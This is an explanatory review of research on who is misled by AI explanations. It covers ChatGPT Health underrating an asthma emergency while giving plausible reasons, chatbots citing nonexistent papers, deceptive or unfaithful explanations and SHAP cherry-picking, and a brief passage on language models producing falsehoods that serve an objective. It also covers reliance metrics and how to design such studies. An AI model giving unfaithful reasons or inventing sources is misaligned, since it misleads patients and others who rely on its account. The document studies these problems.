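# Who is misled by AI explanations, and when: individual traits and circumstances

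## What makes an AI explanation misleading, and when has it changed behaviour?

An AI explanation is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. A bank may list the factors that counted most in a credit decision, a program that sorts documents may highlight the words it weighed most heavily, and a chatbot usually gives a few sentences of reasons with its answer. The field that develops such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had an explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). Developers offer explanations so that people can catch errors, hold institutions to account and decide how far to trust a machine. But an explanation can also leave its reader more mistaken than before, and some readers are probably easier to mislead than others.

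Medical advice is an everyday example. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written patient cases to ChatGPT Health, the health service in OpenAI's chatbot, over three days in January. One case described a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for twelve hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The physicians who set the correct answers for the test agreed that the only right one was the emergency department, but ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent in 28 of 32 runs. The responses reprinted in the paper advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The stated reason was that the attack did not look immediately life-threatening, because the patient could still speak in full sentences and wasn't using the neck muscles to breathe.

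These reasons are sensible, since doctors do look for both signs. But half of the runs also included test results showing high blood carbon dioxide, low oxygen and low peak flow (how fast a person can blow air out), a combination that suggests the lungs are about to fail. Ashwin Ramaswamy, the lead author, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that ChatGPT Health's explanation mentioned early signs that the patient's breathing was failing, even though its advice was to wait. The tone does little to help a patient spot the error either. Mahmud Omar, another of the study's authors, says in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* that a language model gives wrong answers as confidently as right ones, whereas an unsure doctor would hedge or order another test.

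The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health underrated more than half of emergencies rests on two scenarios, this asthma case and one diabetic emergency. It underrated the danger in 33 of their 64 runs, and 28 of those 33 were asthma runs. It never underrated the danger in 128 runs of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). No patient read any of these answers, so the test shows only that an explanation could mislead someone.

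A misleading explanation is a set of reasons given by an AI system that tend to produce a false belief about the right answer, or about how the system reached it, whether or not anyone intended this. A deceptive explanation is a misleading explanation that someone made or chose in order to mislead. Experimenters also use "deceptive" for false explanations that they wrote or commissioned for a study. A bare answer is the AI's answer without any explanation, which in the example is "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". Reliance means acting on an AI system's answer, and over-reliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means acting on the answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

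### Wrong answers and misreported reasons

The definition of a misleading explanation covers two faults that can occur separately. The asthma explanation supports a wrong answer. Other explanations, which researchers call unfaithful, misreport how the system reached its answer. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses credit and cites "employment stability", a factor its model does not use. The refusal may be sound, but an applicant who then spends a year in a steady job, hoping for a better result, has acted on a false belief about the system.

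Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied an applicant credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that applicants easily confuse. An accurate answer to the first can still be a poor guide to the applicant's finances, because a model may rely on proxies that predict default without causing it. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) uses "misleading" for both inaccurate predictions and unfaithful explanations. The label is sensible, but anyone checking an explanation has to know which fault to look for. A second doctor can establish that the asthma patient belongs in hospital, but cannot tell from the text whether full sentences and relaxed neck muscles influenced ChatGPT Health's choice. Ramaswamy describes a mismatch between danger signs in the explanation and reassurance in the advice, which is some reason to doubt that they did.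 Bove and colleagues note that explanations a language model writes on request come with no guarantee of faithfulness.

Invented references are probably the most familiar case of misreporting. The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds* describes an audit in which researchers asked five chatbots health questions and judged about half of the answers problematic. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. Some of the listed papers did not exist, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*. A reference to a nonexistent paper misstates what the answer is based on, even if the answer is correct. The rate of problematic answers is likely lower in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote their questions to draw out misleading answers and tested free versions from February 2025.

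### Altered answers and altered reasons

In the cases so far, nobody has tampered with the model's answer or its reasons. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) considers what happens when a person or company between the model and the recipient can change the answer, the reasons or both. Including the case where neither is changed, there are four combinations. The three dishonest examples below are adapted from the paper.

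| | Reasons faithful to the model | Reasons unfaithful to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own answer** | A bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts, and the bank passes on the refusal and the reason. | A hiring model rejects a candidate partly because of gender, and the employer leaves gender out of the reasons. |
| **An altered answer** | A doctor replaces the treatment a model recommended with one that costs her less effort, and shows the patient the factors that the model would have cited for the substitute. | A bank employee refuses a loan to someone she dislikes, claims that the model recommended it, and makes up a reason. |

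The doctor lies to the patient about which treatment the model recommended, but her reasons still count as faithful because the model would have produced them for the treatment she reports. Schneider and colleagues also prove that someone with no knowledge of the subject cannot detect certain altered answers.

They measure the damage to the reasons with a quantity called explanation fidelity. Suppose that an explanation gives each factor a relevance score. Write $H^*$ for the scores that a trusted reference method assigns for the reported answer, and $H^D$ for the scores that the recipient sees. Then

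$$\text{explanation fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert H^* - H^D \rVert}{\lVert H^* \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Say the hiring model gave qualifications a score of 3 and gender a score of 4. The full list has length 5. If the employer sets gender to zero, the difference has length 4, and fidelity falls from 1 to 0.2. If the employer instead doubles both scores, fidelity drops to 0, although the candidate can still see that gender counted for more than qualifications. Schneider and colleagues therefore report a companion measure, decision fidelity, which captures how well one could recover the model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. Consistent doubling need not harm that at all. Meanwhile the doctor's explanation has a perfect explanation fidelity of 1, so a high score is no protection against a switched answer.

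In this table, "the model's own answer" means the answer nobody has altered, whether or not it is correct. ChatGPT Health's advice to the asthma patient therefore belongs in the top row. If the reasons were also faithful, Schneider and colleagues would class the whole output as telling the truth. The explanation would still be misleading in the sense defined above, because it steers a sick person away from the hospital. The four combinations leave out whether the answer was right, which is essential for the person receiving it.

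### Where intent comes in

An explanation's low fidelity doesn't show whether anyone meant to deceive. Schneider and colleagues concede that one person may call an explanation deceptive and another merely inaccurate or simplified. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) examines that disagreement in more detail by distinguishing unintentional from intentional deception. Unintentional deception arises from the limits of explanation methods and from human factors. Intentional deception works through fabrication (the bank employee's made-up reason), concealment (the employer's omission of gender) and manipulation. Tekkesinoglu places a grey area between the two, which varies by degree of intent and degree of action. In this area, people know a method's limitations and either wilfully ignore them or exploit them when it suits.

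SHAP, a widely used technique, scores how much each factor contributed to a prediction. Martens and colleagues observe that approximate SHAP, run twice on the same decision with different random seeds, can return two different sets of "important" factors. A lender that knows this and sends out the first result is ignoring a known flaw, while one that reruns the method until an awkward factor drops off the list is exploiting the flaw, even though it has invented nothing. Different methods can also disagree, and Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in XAI*, stress that even one method can yield several explanations for one decision. Bove and colleagues warn that a malicious practitioner can pick whichever explanation best rationalises an unfair decision. An auditor sees only the explanation the company chose, and Tekkesinoglu worries that auditors and regulators will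 struggle to tell strategic misuse from a choice of method made in good faith.

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, make a simpler distinction between "pitfalls", which are harmful effects that arise without any intention to deceive, and "dark patterns", which are features that designers build to manipulate users. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, address deliberate deception, noting that research on which explanations people find most satisfying can also help someone who wants to write deceptive ones.

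When a chatbot misleads someone, there may be no human deceiver. Thormann (2026), a doctoral student in philosophy, uses the philosopher James Mahon's definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. It is disputed whether language models have beliefs or intentions, so it is unclear whether they can deceive in this sense. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) places false output on a spectrum, from by-products of training to output selected because it advances an objective, and allows that one false statement can have both origins. Better training signals may fix a by-product but won't be enough for a system that pursues a goal. The origin matters much less to the asthma patient, who would read the same sentences in either case. We can therefore study who is misled without first settling whether machines have intentions.

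### Trust, belief, decision and lasting change

"Misled" is also an imprecise word for what happens to the reader. Studies often fail to distinguish between four outcomes, though a person can show one without the others.

Rated trust is how reliable or trustworthy people say a system seems when a researcher asks them. It is easy to measure and easy to raise. An earlier version of Ehsan and Riedl's paper, *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), mentions "placebic" explanations, which designers can use to win trust even though they contain no justification. A bank that explains a refusal by saying the application "did not meet our criteria" is giving something close to a placebic explanation. Someone who receives such an explanation may think well of the system and still ignore its next recommendation.

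A changed belief is a change in what the reader thinks is true, such as whether the asthma attack can wait. Schneider and colleagues, for instance, asked raters how far they agreed with a classification, and nothing depended on their answer. A changed decision is a change in what the person then chooses to do, such as calling an ambulance or going to bed. Belief and decision can differ even within one study. KIOS describes an experiment by Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues in which laypeople consulted chatbots about invented medical scenarios. Participants identified the condition only about a third of the time, yet 43% chose the right next step, presumably because some recognised that the condition was serious without being able to name it. OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since corrected some of the problems. The experiment also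 tested the whole conversation with a chatbot, including what users forgot to mention, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of the chatbot's reasons.

Lasting change means that a person goes on doing a task differently afterwards, perhaps checking less or repeating the AI's error when the AI is no longer there. The nearest thing to a public case appears in Illingworth (2026), *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. A 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, read that bromide could replace it, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, with a bromide level of 1,700 milligrams per litre against a normal maximum of 7.3, and spent three weeks in hospital. But an answer without an explanation might have done just as much harm. Illingworth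 reports no reason that ChatGPT gave for the swap, and the man had already read that salt was bad for him, had studied nutrition, and saw the diet as an experiment on himself.

All of the everyday evidence has that gap. The asthma test included explanations but no readers. Bean's experiment recorded decisions but did not separate the effect of the AI's reasons from the effect of its answers. In the bromide case, behaviour changed for months, but no explanation was recorded. None of this evidence can answer the main question here, which is whether an explanation changes a decision beyond what the answer alone would have done, and for whom.

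Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 people decide wrongly about the asthma case with no AI, 50 after a bare wrong answer, and 58 after the same answer with reasons. The AI has added 28 errors, and the explanation accounts for 8 of them. An explanation could also reduce errors. According to Martens and colleagues, one purpose of explanations is to reveal erroneous reasoning, and a patient who reads about warning signs of respiratory failure might go straight to hospital despite the advice. Alpsancar and Klenk (2026), in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, likewise hold that explanations can lower the risk of being deceived by AI while creating risks of their own.

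Finding out who is misled requires the same subtraction within each group. If reasons add 12 errors per 100 among people without medical training and 2 per 100 among nurses, the explanation misleads untrained people more. Nurses would presumably make fewer errors in all three conditions, but that alone is no evidence that they resist a misleading explanation better.

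## How do researchers model and measure the effect?

Many researchers assume that an explanation changes a decision by first changing something in the reader's mind. They often describe this process with the stimulus-organism-response (S-O-R) model, which the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell introduced in *An Approach to Environmental Psychology* (1974) to explain how surroundings affect people. A shop, for instance, is a stimulus that can change how much pleasure, arousal and control a visitor feels. Those feelings are the state of the organism, and they make the visitor want to stay or leave, which is the response. A researcher can observe the stimulus and the response but has to infer the organism's state, usually from a questionnaire.

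### Applying the model to an explanation

When ChatGPT Health tells an asthma patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and gives its reasons, the stimulus is the answer with the reasons, and the comparison is the answer alone.

The organism covers several of the reader's states. Credibility is how believable the advice seems. Trust, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines it, involves being willing to be vulnerable to another party, here the AI system. Confidence is how sure readers are of their own judgement, and effort is how hard they think about the advice. An explanation can affect these states in opposing ways. For example, the remark that the patient can still speak in full sentences may make waiting seem reasonable, but it also gives the patient a claim to check. The response is what the patient then does, such as going to hospital or going to bed.

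Traits and circumstances are moderators that can act on either link. A nurse who sees the high carbon dioxide reading may give little weight to the full sentences, so the explanation hardly makes the advice more credible to her. Her training moderates the link from stimulus to organism. Suppose two patients both believe the advice, but one lives across the road from a hospital and goes anyway, while the other lives two hours away and stays at home. Distance moderates the link from organism to response. A study that records only decisions can't separate these cases, although they call for different remedies, since teaching people more medicine wouldn't help a patient who stays at home because of the distance.

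### Consequences, and a review of 107 experiments

Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, used the scheme to sort 107 user experiments on explainable AI. They added a fourth stage, consequences, which they credit to Goldfried and Sprafkin (1976). Consequences include how well people do the task, how long they take and how much they engage with the system. In the asthma case, the response is staying at home, and the consequence is whether the patient gets worse. They also divided the organism stage into perceptions of the explanation and perceptions of the system as a whole, since someone can find an explanation clear and still doubt the system.

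Reinhard and colleagues found the experiments by searching 20 leading journals and conference proceedings in information systems and human-computer interaction, a search that ended in May 2025. Of the 853 results, 74 qualified, and following up citations added 33 more. They could therefore find studies in medical or psychology journals only through citations, and they concede that their coverage is not exhaustive. Their tally still gives a fair idea of what researchers in these two fields have studied.

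| Variable | Place in the model | Studies, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI system | Organism | 51 |
| Confidence | Organism | 20 |
| Mental effort | Organism | 15 |
| Acceptance of the AI's advice | Response | 37 |
| Recognition of wrong advice | Response | 7 |
| Task performance | Consequence | 35 |
| Domain expertise | Moderator | 19 |
| Technical literacy | Moderator | 12 |
| Cognitive style | Moderator | 10 |
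| Personality | Moderator | 9 |
| Task complexity | Moderator | 9 |

Nearly half of the studies measured trust, but only seven recorded whether people recognised wrong advice, the outcome closest to the question of who is misled. The figures for traits probably overstate how many studies tested whether a trait changes the effect of an explanation, because they count any study that took the trait into account, perhaps only as a control variable.

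Neglecting wrong advice matters because average performance can hide how often people are misled. Reinhard and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations improved overall performance but made people worse at spotting the AI's errors, although in another experiment one type of explanation helped people identify wrong advice. For example, if an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases (the numbers are invented) and explanations persuade people to accept ten more of its right answers and three more of its wrong ones, accuracy rises by seven points even though people are misled more often. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality.

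Other gaps concern the settings. Most of the experiments ran online, and many used mock-ups or scripted answers instead of a working AI system. That lets an experimenter decide exactly when the answer will be wrong, but participants have little to lose by believing it. Reinhard and colleagues found little work on generative AI such as ChatGPT, whose conversational style differs from the decision-support and recommender systems that earlier experimenters studied. They also point out that consequences can feed back into the organism, and that researchers have not yet tried to trace this loop. For example, a patient who waits and recovers may trust the next answer more.

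The biggest weakness of the S-O-R model is that it assigns roles to variables without predicting their effects. In the reviewed experiments, explanations often raised trust, sometimes left it unchanged and sometimes lowered it, and all three results fit the model equally well. Researchers can also assign the same variable different roles. Reinhard and colleagues list task complexity as a moderator but note that an earlier study treated it as a mediator. Herz and Klesel (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Theorizing Explanations* because earlier work had criticised research on explainable AI for weak theoretical grounding. S-O-R is a useful checklist of what to measure, but researchers need another theory to make falsifiable predictions.

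### When people weigh reasons and when they go by cues

Researchers usually propose dual-process theory to explain the effect. It distinguishes fast, automatic and effortless thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate and effortful thinking (System 2). A reader using System 1 might accept the asthma advice because it sounds medical, while a reader using System 2 would ask whether speaking in full sentences rules out an emergency.

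To apply the theory, researchers need to know which conditions favour each mode. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that people save effort when they face many similar decisions, each with little at stake, and can neither verify the advice easily nor learn soon whether they were right. Conflict encourages closer thought, so an explanation that relies on a factor the reader had overlooked may prompt a second look. It follows that people should examine reasons least when they already like the answer, as an asthma patient might when hoping to stay at home and advised to do so. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* mentions earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning.

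The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, has a similar division. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. When people are both motivated and able to do this, they take the central route, and whether they are persuaded depends largely on the strength of the arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the source's standing or the number of arguments.

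Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 on students who heard a proposal for a compulsory final examination. Some students believed it might apply to them, and others believed it would start only after they had left. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who might have to sit the exam, while the others responded more to whether the proposal came from an expert source.

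Motivation also depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) contrast sending an unprofessional email to one's boss with misjudging the mood of a tweet. Most people would presumably read an AI's reasoning about the email more carefully.

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attentive readers of AI explanations will be persuaded more by good reasons than by poor ones, while inattentive readers will respond to cues such as an explanation's presence, length or confident tone, almost regardless of its content. Comparing answers with and without explanations can't test this, because either the reasons or the cues could lead more people to follow the explained answers. The experiment also needs an explanation with poor or empty reasons, such as a placebic one. If people follow answers with empty reasons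 as often as answers with good ones, they are responding to the cues.

Both theories allow that careful readers can be misled. A misleading explanation may contain a plausible argument, and someone who thinks hard about it without the relevant knowledge could end up more convinced than someone who skimmed it. It is therefore useful to distinguish motivation from ability, since a person can have plenty of one and none of the other. Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, mostly reflects motivation, while medical training provides ability.

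The flexibility also means that researchers could explain any result after the fact. They can say that careful people who resist a misleading explanation spotted the flaw, and that those who fall for it were persuaded by its arguments. To rule this out, researchers have to establish beforehand how strong the arguments seem, for example by having a separate group rate them. Measuring how people process an explanation would also help. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure System 1 or System 2 directly, and suggest tracking eye or mouse movements in future work.

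### Measures of reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI overstates its influence, because they would have reached many of the same answers alone. Researchers therefore tend to ask for an answer, show the AI's advice and then let the person revise. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind. The simplest measure it allows is the switching rate:

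$$\text{switching rate} = \frac{\text{decisions changed to match the AI}}{\text{decisions on which the person and the AI first disagreed}}$$

For numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A homeowner expects a roof repair to cost 4,000 dollars, hears 10,000 from a chatbot and settles on 7,000. The weight given to the advice is the change in the homeowner's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the chatbot's, which is 3,000/6,000, or 0.5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down.) A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it in full. The weight is undefined when the first estimate already equals the AI's.

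Both measures register influence and ignore whether the influence was for the better. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, addressed this with two ratios. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, covers the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{switches to right advice} + \text{refusals of right advice}}$$

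Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers the cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{refusals of wrong advice}}{\text{refusals of wrong advice} + \text{switches to wrong advice}}$$

Someone whose reliance on the AI is fully appropriate scores 1 on both ratios. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each judge 20 yes-or-no cases and get 12 right before seeing any advice. For each of them, the AI contradicts five of the right answers and six of the wrong ones.

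| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses wrong advice (5 chances) | 3 | 0 |
| Switches to right advice (6 chances) | 3 | 0 |
| Switching rate | 5 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| RSR | 0.6 | 0 |
| RAIR | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right answers at the end | 13 | 7 |

Ana and Ben switch equally often, but the AI slightly improves Ana's results and makes Ben's much worse. A natural measure of how often people are misled is 1 minus RSR, the share of their right answers that wrong advice overturns. It is 0.4 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Experimenters measure the effect of explanations by comparing this figure between people who saw them and people who saw only the AI's answers.

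*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) illustrates why it helps to report the two ratios separately. Participants who saw explanations with examples had an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than participants who saw no explanation (a 95% confidence interval). Their RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than that of participants whose explanations only listed features (a 99% interval). Examples may therefore make people more willing to follow advice whether it is right or wrong, which a single accuracy score could hide. But both intervals come close to zero, and the two comparisons use different baselines.

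The ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. For example, they don't count a patient who already thinks that the asthma attack can wait and becomes certain of it because of the explanation. The ratios also require people to give an answer before they see the explanation, which may itself protect them from being misled. Matschak and colleagues recommend this step as one safeguard against over-reliance. Experiments that routinely include it may well underestimate how often explanations mislead people who simply ask a chatbot.

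RSR is also hard to compare between groups, because it includes only cases that a person first got right, and experts get more of the hard cases right than novices do. An expert's RSR is therefore based partly on hard cases, where wrong advice may be more tempting, while a novice's is based mostly on easy ones. Unless researchers match the cases, similar RSRs don't mean that experts and novices are equally resistant to wrong advice.

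Readers should also check definitions, because "over-reliance" can refer to different counts of the same behaviour. Suppose the AI also gives Ana wrong advice in two cases where she had already chosen the same wrong answer, and she keeps her answers. She then ends up with the AI's wrong answer in four of the seven cases of wrong advice, or 57%. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis defines over-reliance as the number of right answers changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements, which gives two out of 11, or 18%. If over-reliance is instead measured as 1 minus RSR, hers is 40%.

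These measures also require a known right answer, which many questions to a chatbot don't have. And they record whether the advice was right but not whether the explanation was, a distinction that is especially important in studies of misleading explanations. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Katelyn Morrison and colleagues that treats the correctness of the explanation separately, so that a correct answer with a faulty explanation gets its own category.

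### Does a trait change the effect?

With a measure chosen, the next step is to test whether a trait makes people easier or harder to mislead. Take only cases in which the AI is wrong, and let "follow" be the probability that a person goes along with it. Then

$$\text{follow} = b_0 + b_1E + b_2Z + b_3(E \times Z)$$

where $E$ is 1 if the person sees an explanation and 0 if the person sees a bare answer. $Z$ stands for the trait, here 1 for high scorers on a test of reflective thinking and 0 for low scorers. The following percentages are invented.

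| | Bare wrong answer | Wrong answer with explanation | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| High scorers | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

The baseline $b_0$ is 0.40, the rate at which low scorers follow a bare wrong answer. The explanation's effect on low scorers, $b_1$, is 0.15. High scorers follow bare wrong answers at a rate of 0.25, so $b_2$ is −0.15. The interaction $b_3$, the difference in the explanation's effect between the groups, is 0 because the explanation adds 15 points in both. High scorers err less under both conditions, but the trait does not moderate the explanation's effect. If explained answers had misled only 30% of the high scorers, the explanation would have added 5 points for them and $b_3$ would be −0.10. In that case one could say that reflective people resist misleading explanations better.

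A study that showed everyone an explanation would find high scorers 15 points less likely to follow the wrong answer, but it could not show that the same gap exists without an explanation.

Whether the two groups appear to differ also depends on the scale. Many researchers analyse yes-or-no decisions with logistic regression, which uses odds, the probability of following divided by the probability of not following. In the table, the explanation multiplies the odds by 1.83 for low scorers and by 2.00 for high scorers. A logistic model would therefore show a small interaction, with reflective people *more* affected, although the explanation misleads 15 extra people per 100 in each group. Both calculations are correct, but percentage points count the additional people misled, which is easier to relate to harm.

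An explanation that makes people follow wrong answers might make them follow all answers. To check, researchers must include right answers and test whether the explanation's effect depends on the AI being right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Overall, explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice, but their effect on following the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against reading the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

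The estimate of that interaction was 0.143 on the logistic scale, with a standard error of 0.165. In terms of odds, this is compatible with the effect of an explanation differing between right and wrong advice by a factor of about 0.8 to 1.6, so a sizeable difference remains possible. Studying whom explanations mislead means adding a trait to the model, and the resulting three-way interaction is even harder to estimate.

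### What trust can explain

S-O-R studies often claim that explanations change decisions by changing trust or some other state of the organism. Experimenters who assign explanations at random can say that the explanations caused differences in both trust and decisions. But they rarely assign trust at random, so their evidence that trust affects decisions is correlational.

Suppose an explanation raises trust by one point on a seven-point scale, and people whose trust is one point higher follow wrong advice 10 percentage points more often. A standard mediation analysis would attribute 10 percentage points of the explanation's effect to trust. If half of the association arises because people with good past experiences of chatbots trust and follow them more, the true contribution is 5 points. When the questionnaire comes after the tasks, following the advice may also raise reported trust, since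 people who have just followed an AI twelve times have a reason to call it trustworthy. Matschak and colleagues structured their experiment with S-O-R, randomised only the explanation, and asked about trust and responsibility after the tasks.

A stronger design would vary trust directly, for instance by telling some participants that the system has a good record and others that it has a poor one. This might also change how hard participants think, so the experimenter would have to measure both trust and effort.

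Rated trust is not a good substitute for observing decisions either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on the AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The ratings' correlation with how often participants used its explanations was only 0.26.

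### Why interactions need so many people

Even a well-designed study may be too small to detect a moderator. Imagine four groups of $n$ people, as in the table of low and high scorers, with one decision per person and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for each decision. Each group's percentage has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The explanation's effect among low scorers is a difference between two such percentages, so its variance is $2\sigma^2/n$, and the same holds among high scorers. Averaging the two effects gives a variance of

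$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

but subtracting one from the other, which is what the interaction requires, gives $4\sigma^2/n$. The standard error is twice as large. Since standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, it takes 16 times as many.

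When about 40% of people follow the AI, the variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.24. A study then needs roughly 335 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point average effect at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 5,350 for the same chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference in the effect between low and high scorers. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited 309 people on average.

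That comparison is somewhat too harsh, because most experiments collect several decisions from each person and so measure each person more precisely. But extra decisions don't add people, and traits vary only between people. Showing every participant answers both with and without explanations would help more, since each person then serves as their own comparison. However, seeing one explanation may change how someone treats the next answer that lacks one. A study also needs more people when its groups are uneven. If only one participant in ten is a specialist, it needs nearly three times as many people as it would if half were.

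Small samples lead to two kinds of error. A researcher may find a significant effect among novices but not among experts, and conclude that expertise protects people without testing whether the two effects differ. And when a study of 400 people does find a significant interaction, it is likely to overestimate the difference between the groups. At that sample size, the estimated difference has to exceed about 19 points to be significant, so if the true difference is 7.5 points, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least two and a half times the true difference.

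## How much does a misleading explanation add to a wrong answer?

On average, a wrong AI answer given with reasons probably misleads a few more people in every hundred than the same answer given alone. This estimate is uncertain because most experiments either have no group that saw the answer alone or measure something other than decisions. Some explanations have a much larger effect. In an experiment on route choice, long or selective explanations changed people's decisions about four times as often as a recommendation without explicit reasons.

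### Wrong answers with ordinary explanations

Matschak and colleagues compared AI recommendations with and without explanations in an experiment with 200 online participants, who judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Everyone could revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation, and 102 people also saw SHAP scores for how much the car's features had contributed to that recommendation. The model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers tampered with its input data until half of the recommendations were wrong. The explanations were ordinary SHAP accounts of how the model had reached its answers, and the researchers didn't falsify them.

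On average, each participant abandoned about one right answer for a wrong one. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was 0.105, from which one can work out the difference between the groups:

$$\text{difference} = r \times \frac{s_y}{s_x} = 0.105 \times \frac{1.380}{0.501} \approx 0.29$$

Here $r$ is the correlation, $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the number of right answers abandoned, and $s_x$ is the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 for people who saw explanations and 0 for everyone else. People who saw explanations therefore abandoned an average of about 1.14 right answers, compared with 0.85 for people who didn't. Since each person faced six wrong recommendations, the explanations added about five errors per 100 wrong recommendations. With only 200 people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from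 roughly two fewer errors per 100 to eleven more.

Matschak and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations lead people to follow more wrong advice. They base this on participants' ratings of how transparent the AI was. Explanations raised these ratings, and people who gave higher ratings abandoned right answers more often. These people also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following wrong advice. But among people with the same trust and the same view of responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer right answers, perhaps because understanding a recommendation helps people to reject it. In the statistical model, perceived transparency has an effect of 0.211 through trust, 0.217 through responsibility and −0.255 directly, for a net effect of 0.173.

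But these links are correlational, because the researchers randomised only the explanations. Rated transparency also had almost the same net association with switching to *right* advice (0.174), so people who found the AI clearer seem to have followed it more in general. The randomised comparison is more reliable, and it doesn't show whether the explanations did any harm.

The effect may have been small because the researchers wanted errors that were clear enough for people to identify, and because the AI was wrong half the time, which gave people little reason to rely on it. Still, the estimate is close to the 2.3-point difference that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported in how often people overrode wrong advice.

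### Written rationales in a screening task

SHAP scores are very different from a chatbot's fluent prose. A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, tested explanations closer to that prose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups over 3,002 decisions. One group worked without AI, another saw only a language model's recommendations, and the third saw recommendations with a written rationale.

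The rationales made screeners follow the AI more often without making their decisions any better than bare recommendations did. Successive versions of the paper agree on this but differ on whether the rationales were at least better than no AI. In the 2025 abstract, Lane and colleagues reported that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. An earlier draft had the more hopeful title *The Narrative AI Advantage?*

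The later version also reports that screeners who read the rationales were especially willing to reject an idea when the AI recommended doing so, including ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. They made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against the AI. A recommendation to reject may be more persuasive because one convincing flaw seems like enough reason to turn down a proposal, whereas a case for accepting it has to answer every doubt.

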